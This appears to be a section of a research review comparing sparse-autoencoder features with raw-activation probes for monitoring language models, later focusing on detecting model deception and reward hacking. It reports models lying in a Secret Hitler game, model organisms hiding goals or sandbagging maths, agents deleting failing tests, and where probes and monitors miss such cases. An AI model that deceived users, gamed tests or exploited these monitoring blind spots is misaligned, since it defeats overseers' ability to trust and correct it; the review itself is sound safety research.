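Developers often have little data on the harms that worry them most, and the examples they have may be mislabeled. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected features to help most under these conditions. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

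To measure what features add, the study first used validation examples to choose among five methods that use raw activations. It then added feature classifiers to the options and checked whether the chosen method did better on separate test examples. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding options doesn't always help, because a method can do best on the validation examples partly by luck.

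They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data.** They trained on between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- **Imbalance.** Between 5% and 95% of the examples had the property of interest.
- **Wrong marks.** They reversed the marks on up to half of the training examples.
- **Distribution shift.** On eight tasks, they tested on altered examples, such as translated texts.

Features gave no meaningful average improvement under any of the four conditions, although the procedure chose feature classifiers for up to 40 tasks in some settings. With mislabeled examples or distribution shift, the validation examples would have been unreliable for choosing between classifiers, so the researchers compared a feature classifier directly with logistic regression on raw activations. Raw activations did better under distribution shift.

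The researchers suspected that the feature classifiers did worse on the shifted tasks because they relied on features with only an accidental link to the task, and they used labels to investigate. For three of the shifted tasks, one language model labelled the eight most important features and another ranked them by how relevant their labels were. Dropping the less relevant features raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and by 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

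The main problem was that relevant features stopped working. For the task of recognizing the phrase "living room", the dictionary had a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms". This feature scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature fired less strongly on every translation than on the English phrase, and it did not fire on the French one at all. Weng and colleagues' features for sexual exploitation weakened in a similar way in Hindi. The feature classifier in Anthropic's study still performed well on translated text, possibly because it could use many features instead of depending on one.

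Classifiers trained on raw activations are not always reliable under distribution shift either. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained classifiers to recognize whether a model can answer a question from the information it has. On questions like those in training, raw-activation probes were right about 90% of the time and the best single features about 80%. Both were erratic on other kinds of question. For example, the probe did badly on questions about celebrities, and the features did badly on yes-or-no questions. The dictionary contained features that worked on these other questions, but the usual method of picking the features that best fit the training examples had missed them.

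### How pooling changes the comparison

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they combine the tokens of a text. A classifier can use only the last token or pool information from all of them. Bricken and colleagues found that features beat raw activations on all the synthetic datasets only when they took each feature's highest value in the prompt. On the human-written prompts, using only the last token worked better. They suspect that pooling leads the classifier to overfit because it provides about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

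Taking the highest value across tokens suits features because each one is zero on most tokens and responds to something fairly specific. Each entry in a raw activation mixes many concepts, and taking the highest value of each entry separately combines numbers from different tokens into a result that may not match anything the model computed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* reports that this kind of pooling helps classifiers trained on features and hurts those trained on raw activations.

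Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave raw activations a pooling method of their own, the attention probe. It learns two lists of weights, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The weights $v$ score each token, and $q$ determines how much that token counts. When both methods read only the last token, features won on 2.2% of tasks. Pooling the features raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once raw activations could use an attention probe. More than half of the apparent gain had come from comparing pooled features with a method that read one token.

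Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, added up each feature's values over a whole text and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Classifiers trained on these yes-or-no values reached F1 scores above 0.8 on safety tasks such as detecting harmful prompts and toxic language. They beat both word counts and probes on raw activations, but the probes read only the last token, while the feature classifiers used the whole text.

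Gallifant and colleagues also trained toxicity classifiers in English and tested them in other languages. Their F1 was 15% to 20% lower than that of classifiers trained in the test language. In the multilingual tests, classifiers using all the features got the highest scores, but those using small groups of features, chosen because their averages differed most between toxic and harmless text, did better on average and varied less. A developer who cannot test a monitor in every language may prefer the small groups.

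OpenAI's activation-monitoring study compared probes on features with probes on raw activations in a version of GPT-4o, with tests for harassment, violence, false answers and sentiment. Given enough data, probes on pooled features beat last-token probes on raw activations in most of the tests. But in two of four tests of distribution shift, they did worse than last-token probes that performed equally well on familiar examples. Adding a question about the harm after the text and probing the raw activation at the last token needed the least data and generalized well. This requires extra computation for every text, so the study recommends features when a developer has the resources to train an autoencoder but not to run more computation during use.

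### Personal data in Rakuten's messages

Classifiers trained on features did better than classifiers trained on raw activations in a commercial product. The Japanese technology company Rakuten wanted to remove personal data, such as names and addresses, from messages to its AI agent before processing them further. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the developers couldn't train on customers' personal data for privacy reasons, so they had to train on synthetic messages and hope that the classifier would work on real ones.

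Researchers ran English and Japanese messages through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model separate from the agent. Classifiers then marked each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. On real messages, classifiers trained on features found more of the personal data than classifiers trained on raw activations, and they lost less performance in the move from synthetic to real text. Rakuten deployed the feature classifiers, which also outperformed attention probes.

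Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in those studies. The dictionary was smaller relative to the model, which may have reduced feature splitting. The task also required a decision on each token, while earlier studies classified whole prompts. Finally, Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support Japanese. In tests on synthetic messages, features had an advantage in Japanese and mixed-language text, but not in English-only text.

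The feature classifier outperformed only other probes. A smaller language model that the team trained specifically for this task matched it at marking the exact boundaries of each item, and did better when marking at least half of an item counted as success. Goodfire argues that a developer can add more probes to the same model at almost no extra cost, whereas a specially trained model needs retraining for each new category.

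Goodfire also reports that asking a large language model to find the personal data with similar accuracy cost 10 to 500 times as much as using the probe. Probes on raw activations would save about as much, since most of the cost comes from running Llama.

### A smaller detector

Mallagundla and Patel found a different advantage in November 2026. Their system, TopicScope, assigns one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare, to each token that a model writes. They trained three types of detector on 150 features from each of ten layers, and the same three types on the raw activations of those layers. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B, with features chosen by how much their averages differ between topics. The F1 scores are averaged over the seven topics and multiplied by 100.

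| Detector | F1, features | F1, raw activations | Parameters, features | Parameters, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 96.4 | 96.3 | 2.1 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional network | 95.5 | 97.5 | 3.6 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.4 million | 7.6 million |

Detectors trained on features were much smaller than those trained on raw activations, but no more accurate. A detector that takes 1,500 features as input stays the same size as the monitored model grows, while one that takes raw activations grows with it. Computing the features requires another 3.84 million parameters. With those included, the feature-based detector is about 71% smaller for the recurrent network, 31% for the transformer and 23% for the convolutional network. Even the largest detector in the table is about 0.5% of the size of the model it monitors, so the reduction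 matters mainly to developers who run many detectors at once.

The small detectors also depended on marked data. When Mallagundla and Patel ignored the topics and chose the features with the largest total values, the recurrent network's F1 fell from 96.4 to 87.4. They did not use the features' labels to choose them, although a developer could look up the label of every feature the detector uses.

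### Finding accidental patterns in the training data

Features have helped most with that kind of inspection. Bricken and colleagues looked at the features with the largest weights in their bioweapons classifier and at the prompts that activated them. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which have nothing to do with whether a prompt is dangerous. In three of the synthetic sets, it fired on 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless.

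When the team removed the feature and retrained the classifier, scores fell on the synthetic sets that shared this pattern but stayed about the same on human-written prompts. The accidental pattern had raised the synthetic test scores without making the classifier better at recognizing danger.

The classifier trained on raw activations had learned the same pattern. The team showed that someone could exploit it to make harmful prompts look harmless to both classifiers. The weaknesses they found using the raw-activation classifier's largest weights had far less effect. The classifier trained on readable features still relied on the accidental pattern, which researchers had hoped it would ignore, but people could see the pattern by checking what the features responded to.

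A decision tree can be even easier to check because it is a short series of yes-or-no tests for whether particular features fire. A simplified tree from the same study used three features, one for dangerous pathogens and two for technical steps in using them as weapons. Trees built on features performed better than trees built on raw activations but were less accurate than classifiers that add up weighted values.

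Smith and colleagues found a similar fault in their data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. They corrected this and other differences in formatting before comparing the methods. The raw-activation probe benefited from the cleaner data too, so the comparison probably understates how useful the features were.

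Researchers can find such faults without features, but it may take more work. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a punctuation feature could distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI text in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human text in a space. They later reached the same conclusion without features when they ran a raw-activation classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

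A standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences also contained mistakes in its marks. One feature often fired on ungrammatical sentences that had been marked as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with the marks on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On sentences with wrong marks, that feature was right considerably more often than a classifier trained on raw activations, which had learned from the wrong marks. The raw-activation classifier could still help find the mistakes, since many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the marks were ungrammatical.

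In a summary of the paper, lead authors Subhash and Josh call this kind of work the best current case for sparse autoencoders. Existing labels made the work considerably easier in practice. They also expect their alternative to fail on some datasets, for instance when the accidental pattern is only the second or third most important thing a classifier has learned. Features separate the patterns that may contribute to a raw-activation classifier's single combined score.

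Labels can also direct the search. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran collections of text through Llama 3.3 70B and looked for pairs of features that fire on the same texts more often than chance would predict. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of texts on which two features fire and $p_{ij}$ is the share on which both do, their measure is

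$$\frac{\ln\big(p_{ij} / (p_i\, p_j)\big)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

This score is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always fire together. If each feature fires on 20 of 1,000 texts and both fire on 15, the score is 0.86. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, like "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues discard pairs whose labels have similar meanings. The remaining pairs are more likely to be accidents of the data.

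To test the method, researchers hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They found the combinations using the features. A language model that read the texts directly found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. The researchers also used the features to examine the training data of Tulu 3, an open model. They found that maths prompts in a special format went with answers containing "I hope it is correct", and that the trained model had learned this pattern.

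Language models may be better at this with a different procedure. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads small batches of training texts and proposes surface patterns that the task does not require. The model writes each pattern as a short true-or-false test that a program can run on every text in the dataset. The method needs no dictionary, but it covers only patterns that such a test can express.

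Labels can also help explain why a classifier fails on particular prompts, if the developer knows which ones to read. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what happens when irrelevant context or new formatting surrounds an unchanged request. They trained linear safety classifiers on features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B and then kept the weights fixed. When a prompt changes, the classifier's score changes by

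$$\sum_j w_j\, \Delta f_j$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $\Delta f_j$ is the change in its value. Suppose a feature with a weight of 3 rises by 0.1, while one with a weight of 0.5 falls by 4. They change the score by 0.3 and −2, so a developer who read labels in order of weight would start with the wrong feature.

Mei and Ma instead picked features whose values changed a lot, and in a consistent direction, across several versions of a prompt. On new versions, these features contributed on average about twice as much to the change in score as the features with the largest weights. Combining their effect with the classifier's score on the original prompt also improved predictions of which prompts the classifier would repeatedly get wrong, raising the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.935 for one model and from 0.901 to 0.958 for the other. These tests used only feature-based classifiers,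 so the results do not show whether raw-activation classifiers would fail less often.

All of this depends on the quality of the labels. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, one feature recognized places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer looking for accidental patterns would probably have discarded that feature. Some features also have no label. Jiang and colleagues had labels for 61,521 of their dictionary's 65,536 features, and suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features before release. A search for accidental patterns involving those harms could miss them.

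Peng and colleagues argue that features are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. A developer with marked examples of a harm needs to do both. A classifier trained on raw activations will usually detect the harm, a known concept, at least as well as one trained on features. Feature labels can help the developer find unknown accidental patterns in the examples and remove them before training. Smith and colleagues point out that these patterns are in the data, so a developer can look for them with the features of a smaller open model and then train a classifier on the larger model they want to monitor, even if that model has no autoencoder.

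## Text about wrongdoing and wrongdoing by the model

Most of the harms in the tests described so far are topics, such as weapons or fraud, and a monitor can detect them from what a text is about. Misconduct by the model may not be apparent from the topic. For example, a model can falsely tell its user that a program passed its tests without ever mentioning deception. A developer who searches the labels for "deception" wants features that fire when the model deceives someone, but may find features that fire when a text discusses deception. Templeton and colleagues warned of this gap, distinguishing knowing about lies from lying.

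A subject-matter feature activates on any text that describes a harm, while a conduct feature activates when the model itself is committing the harm. The table shows how an ideal feature of each kind would behave in four cases.

| Case | Subject-matter feature for deception | Conduct feature for deception |
|---|---|---|
| The model summarizes a novel about a liar | Fires | Silent |
| A user asks how invoice fraud works | Fires | Silent |
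| The model plays a liar at the user's request | Fires | Disputed |
| The model tells its user that failed tests passed | Silent | Fires |

A monitor that detects text about deception, rather than deception by the model, can miss most of the cases that matter and raise many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, 2,000 discuss deception and the model misleads its user in 50, only 5 of which are among the 2,000. A feature that perfectly detects discussion of deception would flag all 2,000 and catch 5 of the 50 cases, whereas one that perfectly detects deception by the model would flag only the 50.

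The usual labelling method favours subject matter over conduct. The labelling model is given web text that the monitored model has read but not written, so the sample contains almost no misconduct by the monitored model. A feature for the model's own deception would get its label from whatever web text activates it, perhaps court testimony or formal denials, and a search for "deception" could miss it.

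An activation depends only on the text so far, so a feature can respond only to what the model computes from that text, such as who is speaking and whether the statement fits what came before, and not to the mere fact that the model generated the words. Tests on supplied text can still mislead if the model would have written something different. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a probe flagged both test models every time when researchers gave them pre-written hostile responses. But pre-written rationalizations did not have the same effect on the probe as those that one of the models wrote itself, even when the meaning was identical.

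### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used lies that models told in a game to test features with deception labels. The game is adapted from the board game *Secret Hitler*, in which players secretly belong to opposing parties. The model is the Fascist Leader and wins immediately if the others elect it President. The researchers wrote the first five rounds in advance. In the sixth, the model is a candidate, and two players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the new President can pardon any offence.

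All 38 models tested lied at least once in the main version of the game. The team also wrote a version about snails and slugs to remove the politics, and all six models tested on it lied. The rates varied, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials.

The researchers then looked at Google's public autoencoder features for Gemma 2. Four features, labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts", did not activate in most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. The four features also did not activate on selected reports from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its use of inside information. In that test, Gemma was reading another model's lie rather than telling one.

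The team also tried to stop the lying by changing feature values in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested more than 100 features, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and the model went on lying whether they turned that feature fully down or fully up. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them. Suppressing three features at once did occasionally prevent a lie, but the text became barely coherent. Turning up the feature labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise produced honest answers.

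Failed steering, like successful steering, is weak evidence about monitoring, because a feature could fire on every lie without causing any of them. The features that did not fire are the more relevant result, but DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many lies they checked, how often each feature fired on them, or how it behaved when a model told the truth.

Without a comparison with honest answers, the secrecy feature is particularly hard to interpret. The prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, so a feature that detects text about secrecy would probably activate just as strongly if the model confessed. The prompt also mentions deception several times. If the deception features did not activate on those mentions either, the problem may be low sensitivity rather than a difference between text about deception and deception by the model. An appendix adds to the uncertainty by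 describing two of the features that did not activate as "consistently flagged", which may refer to the keyword search that found them.

The samples were also small, with 2 to 30 trials per model. The researchers had no budget for computing, and they lost some records when a service they used shut down. They call their findings preliminary. The results are a good reason to test a feature before trusting its deception label, but they cannot show how often such features fail.

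### Insider trading without labels

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels at first. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or refused. They then ranked features by how much their average values differed between the trades and the refusals:

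$$\lvert \mu_{\text{trade}} - \mu_{\text{refuse}} \rvert$$

The two groups formed visibly separate clusters when the team plotted the feature values. The team saw similar patterns with dictionaries for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and concluded that unlabelled activity contains a signal that the deception labels did not capture.

However, this experiment compares trading with refusing, not lying with telling the truth. The features may simply have separated the groups by the format of the text, since a response that makes a trade contains an order with a quantity in it and a refusal doesn't. The labels of the top features in the smaller model suggest this explanation. They include "quantity fields in structured data", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". The same features might also separate legal trades from refusals.

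The ranking is also a weak test of detection. With about 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features will differ between the groups by chance. The researchers would need to test the chosen features on new prompts, including some that lead to lawful trades, to find out whether the features detect misconduct.

### Whether a model that plays a liar is lying

The prompt for Secret Agenda includes an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win". The other players are invented, and the user knows the model's role from the start, so the model's answer deceives no real person. A feature that tracks deception by the model, rather than text about deception, might therefore be correctly inactive here.

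In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this problem affects much of the research. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. An actor who speaks false lines isn't doing this, because the audience knows that the play is fiction. In the experiment with GPT-4 as a stock trader, the model may also have been playing a part, since the prompt assigns it an elaborate character.

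There is some evidence that models treat such scenarios as fiction. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent hiding a breach from the President, and it wrote stage directions about its posture and expression between the lines of dialogue. In scenarios from the same collection, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it describe itself as Gemini again.

Other prompts seem to change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie, and a lie detector should not flag it.

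Smith and colleagues also distinguish planned deception from learned reflexes. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it let out before, without any idea of what its owner will think. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be reacting to the name. The researchers see no reason to assume that reflexes and plans look alike inside a model, so a detector that works on one could miss the other.

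A developer might still want an alarm for all these cases, because a false answer can do harm whatever its cause. But a test that uses only role-play can't show whether a feature would detect a model misleading a user who relies on its answer.

### What could keep deception features silent

If the model is lying but no feature labelled as lying activates, a correctly labelled feature may have low sensitivity. There are three other main explanations. A label may be wrong, so that its feature responds to something else while a feature with an unrelated label tracks the lies. The dictionary may have no feature for lying, even though the model represents it. Or the model may have no single internal representation of lying for a feature to capture.

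Smith and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The program may find each of these moves by searching through positions, without any component that represents a discovered attack. A language model could likewise produce many kinds of deception without any one component that they all share.

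The explanations predict different results for classifiers trained on marked examples:

| Explanation | Classifier on all features | Probe on raw activations | Either one, on a new kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Works | Works | Can work |
| Missing feature | Does worse | Works | The probe can work |
| No single mark | Works on the kind it was trained on | Works on the kind it was trained on | Fails |

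The wrong-label explanation has some support. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's feature values under instructions to answer truthfully and under instructions to deceive. A few features behaved almost like switches, with high values under one instruction and low values under the other. The researchers found these features by comparing the two conditions, not by reading labels. But the features may respond to the instruction rather than to the lie, and a model that deceives its user on its own has no such instruction.

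Labels can also be useful as a rough filter. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) picked 1,598 features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit", and trained a classifier on those features' highest, lowest and average values over each response. On examples like those in training, the classifier caught most lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them required a false-alarm rate above 10%.

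This result is some evidence that features with deception labels contain information about lying. However, the classifier's weights were fitted to marked examples, and 1,598 features can carry a lot of information about the text in general. Comparing it with a classifier trained on 1,598 randomly chosen features would show how much the labels contributed.

### Features and raw activations on four kinds of lie

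Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared classifiers on features with probes on raw activations, using the same layer of Gemma 2 27B for both. The dictionary had 131,072 features. They trained on 1,000 examples of fabrication, exaggeration and omission, and then tested on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark:

- **Identity.** The model has instructions to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
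- **Gender.** Researchers have trained the model to assume that the user has a particular gender and to deny knowing it.
- **Wrong answers.** The model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about biology or computer security after learning that the right one would help someone do harm.
- **Denied knowledge.** The model denies knowing something hazardous that it does know.

The first two columns of numbers give the AUROC of logistic regression trained on the 1,000 examples. The last two come from a classifier trained on half of the same test set and tested on the other half, using activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

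| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Features | Raw activations, same kind of lie | Features, same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Classifiers that read features and classifiers that read raw activations never differ in score by more than 0.05, so information missing from the dictionary was not the main obstacle. The kind of lie in the training data mattered far more. Classifiers trained on the original 1,000 examples scored between 0.41 and 0.58 even when they read the activations after the follow-up question, so the question doesn't explain the gap.

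We would expect this pattern if lies have no single internal mark. It doesn't prove that, because a classifier trained on part of a test set can also learn accidental patterns in that set, and a thousand training examples may be too few to find a mark that does exist.

The AUROCs for denied knowledge are below 0.5, so honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. The effect was stronger in a second model, Mistral Small 3.1, where logistic regression had an AUROC of about 0.13. Reversing its scores would have raised that to about 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents a plain fabrication and a safety-driven denial in opposite ways. Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to respond to subject matter that sounds bad. In this test, the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge and the lie resembles an ordinary refusal, so such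 a probe would score the honest answer as more deceptive.

No training mixture or layer was best for every lie. Training on exaggerations alone worked best for identity lies at an early layer, while training on omissions worked best for denied knowledge. Combining all three types was never best. In Mistral, moving to a deeper layer raised the score from 0.76 to 0.84 on identity lies but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers. The researchers tested only two layers and did no significance tests, so the exact rankings may not be reliable.

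Another problem with the gender test is that the model may not be lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They found limited evidence that most of these models hold the beliefs they appear to lie about. A model trained to deny knowing the user's gender may have learned to give the denial without knowing the gender. If so, a detector that doesn't flag the denial as a lie is correct, but the benchmark counts it as a miss.

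Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new model organisms that state their hidden belief in their written reasoning. For example, one model reasons that the user is female, uses feminine word endings in a French translation, and then denies having any information about the user's gender. The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, where 0.5 is chance. Two probes and a detector based on output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told ordinary models to lie, and 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A high score on prompted lying is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a model with a hidden aim of its own.

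### The same denial from a liar and an honest model

The most direct way to separate conduct from subject matter is to keep the words the same and change whether they are a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) did this with two model organisms that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though one of them had it. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the text gave no clue to which denial was false. A probe on the raw activations distinguished the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

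A feature that responded only to talk of hidden goals could not tell the two denials apart. But the denials came from models with different weights, so the probe might have detected some other difference between them. A second test addresses this by comparing a single model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it doesn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight model organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two trained to hide the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at maths. The maths model's score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model had not connected the question with what it did.

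The probe's success also depended on the character the model was playing. One model organism steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so, but behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character shown to free users may not "believe" it has the goal. Auditors could therefore miss a hidden goal if they question the model in a setting where that goal is inactive.

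These probes had far more training data than those of Moustafa and colleagues. The team assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Half contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Most came from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added. For most of the models tested, other models had written all the examples, yet the probes also detected agents secretly working on a harmful side task. A probe trained on text that a model only reads can therefore also work on the model's own behavior.

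The results weaken the case that lying has no common internal mark, but they don't show that a single feature could capture it, because the probes combined several layers and some combined many tokens. The probes detect statements that the model treats as false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone, so they would miss a model that misleads with carefully chosen truths. For hidden goals, a much simpler measure did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the main probe. It compared how likely the model was, when asked, to admit lying with how likely it was to deny it.

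A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), the probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini, so it could detect only what GLM could infer from the transcript. It would be of little use when the same words are a lie from one model and the truth from another.

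### Finding a direction for reward hacking

Researchers can find clearer examples of misconduct in reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. A coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. Researchers can see this in the changed files without having to decide what the model believed.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agent tasks. Between 50% and 96% of the runs involved reward hacking. Examples include copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem, and reasoning about hidden tests, so the count includes behaviour milder than deleting tests.

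False alarms are less of a problem when the harmful behavior is common. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, about 99% of the alarms from a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate are correct, compared with about 8% when one case in a thousand is harmful.

To find an internal signal, the researchers used simple synthetic examples of code. They computed the average activation $\mu$ on examples with and without reward hacking and subtracted one from the other:

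$$d = \mu_{\text{hack}} - \mu_{\text{no hack}}$$

A new activation $x$ then gets the score $d \cdot x$. Nobody searched for a label at this stage.

The researchers then looked for internet texts with high scores. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described a machine-learning system that hid information in an image to appear to solve its task. Both texts are about gaming a measure, but neither involves the kind of code used to find the direction, which makes it less likely that the direction captures some accidental detail of that code. Templeton and colleagues had built probes in a similar way from a few examples but could not interpret them.

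The model is not cheating when it reads these texts about cheating, so the direction seems to respond to the subject as well as the conduct. This suggests that the two can share a direction in some cases, which is encouraging for label-based monitoring because a feature labelled "gaming a metric" might then fire when the model games one. But an alarm built on the direction could also go off when a model summarizes an article about cheating, so a developer would need to test it on discussions of reward hacking as well as on honest code.

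Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning miss. But when Cooney and colleagues tested models trained to lie, a language model that read the written reasoning beat every probe, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They attribute this partly to having chosen models whose reasoning stated the hidden belief. Written reasoning is likely to be a better source than activations when it states the plan openly, and a worse one when it doesn't.

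Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested detection and kept the subject matter fixed by comparing honest attempts with shortcuts on the same programming problem. They collected 173,561 coding attempts from Qwen3-8B. Their best monitor, which combined activations with simple features of the finished files, had an average AUROC of 0.997 across problems it had not been trained on. They also marked shortcuts that failed. An agent that deletes one test but fails another has still tried to cheat, and a monitor trained only on successful cheating would learn to treat the attempt as harmless.

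Almost all of these shortcuts came from prompts that permitted them, and only 0.9% of attempts under a neutral prompt contained one. The monitor seems unlikely to have learned to detect the permission instead of the behaviour, because its AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 on attempts whose prompts did not contain the permission.

Autoencoder features can support such a monitor too. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained three small models on data with different proportions of reward-hacking examples. Their classifiers used the features without their labels. For models whose training data included such examples, the classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. Because the classifiers learned to distinguish a fully reward-hacking model's text from a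 normal model's, rather than individual hacks from honest answers, they may partly detect which kind of training a model has had.

### Checking a detector with a label

Goodfire used interpretation to check a direction that it had already found from marked examples. A developer who searches a dictionary of features relies much more on the labels, because they determine which features the developer considers at all.

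Suppose the best feature for detecting lies has the label "formal denials". A search for "deception" returns a hundred other features but not this one. A developer who starts with examples marked as lies or honest answers finds it because its values differ between the two. The label then gives the developer a reason to test the feature on truthful denials, where it may raise false alarms.

An incorrect label also does less damage in a check. If that feature were labeled "legal documents", a search would still miss it, but the evidence from marked examples would remain. The developer might run the wrong follow-up test or discard a good feature, but could catch either mistake by running the feature on new examples.

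In the insider-trading experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues thought that labels about trades and quantities supported their detector because those labels fitted the scenario well. Checking the labels was useful for another reason, since they suggest that the detector may detect any trade, legal or not.

Reading the texts that score highest on a direction is also a limited check. Those texts may not resemble the ones near the alarm threshold, and internet text contains few examples of what an agent does in the middle of a task. A direction can have a convincing interpretation and still fail to separate honest conduct from misconduct. Interpretation can reveal a reason to distrust a detector, but the developer needs labeled examples of the model's own conduct to measure how well the detector works.

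## How early a warning can come

An alarm can correctly identify misconduct but go off too late for anyone to prevent it. The fifth premise is that the alarm comes early enough to act on. Whether it does depends on which of four possible deadlines it has to meet.

| The alarm must come before | What this requires |
|---|---|
| The developer releases the model | Conversations or test prompts that bring out the fault, and people with time to review what the monitor flags |
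| Behavioural tests register a fault that training has caused | A comparison between versions of the model, and a threshold chosen before anyone knows the result |
| The model finishes a harmful answer | A score for each token as the model writes it, and very few false alarms |
| A harmful action takes effect | A score before other software carries out the model's command, and a way to hold the command back |

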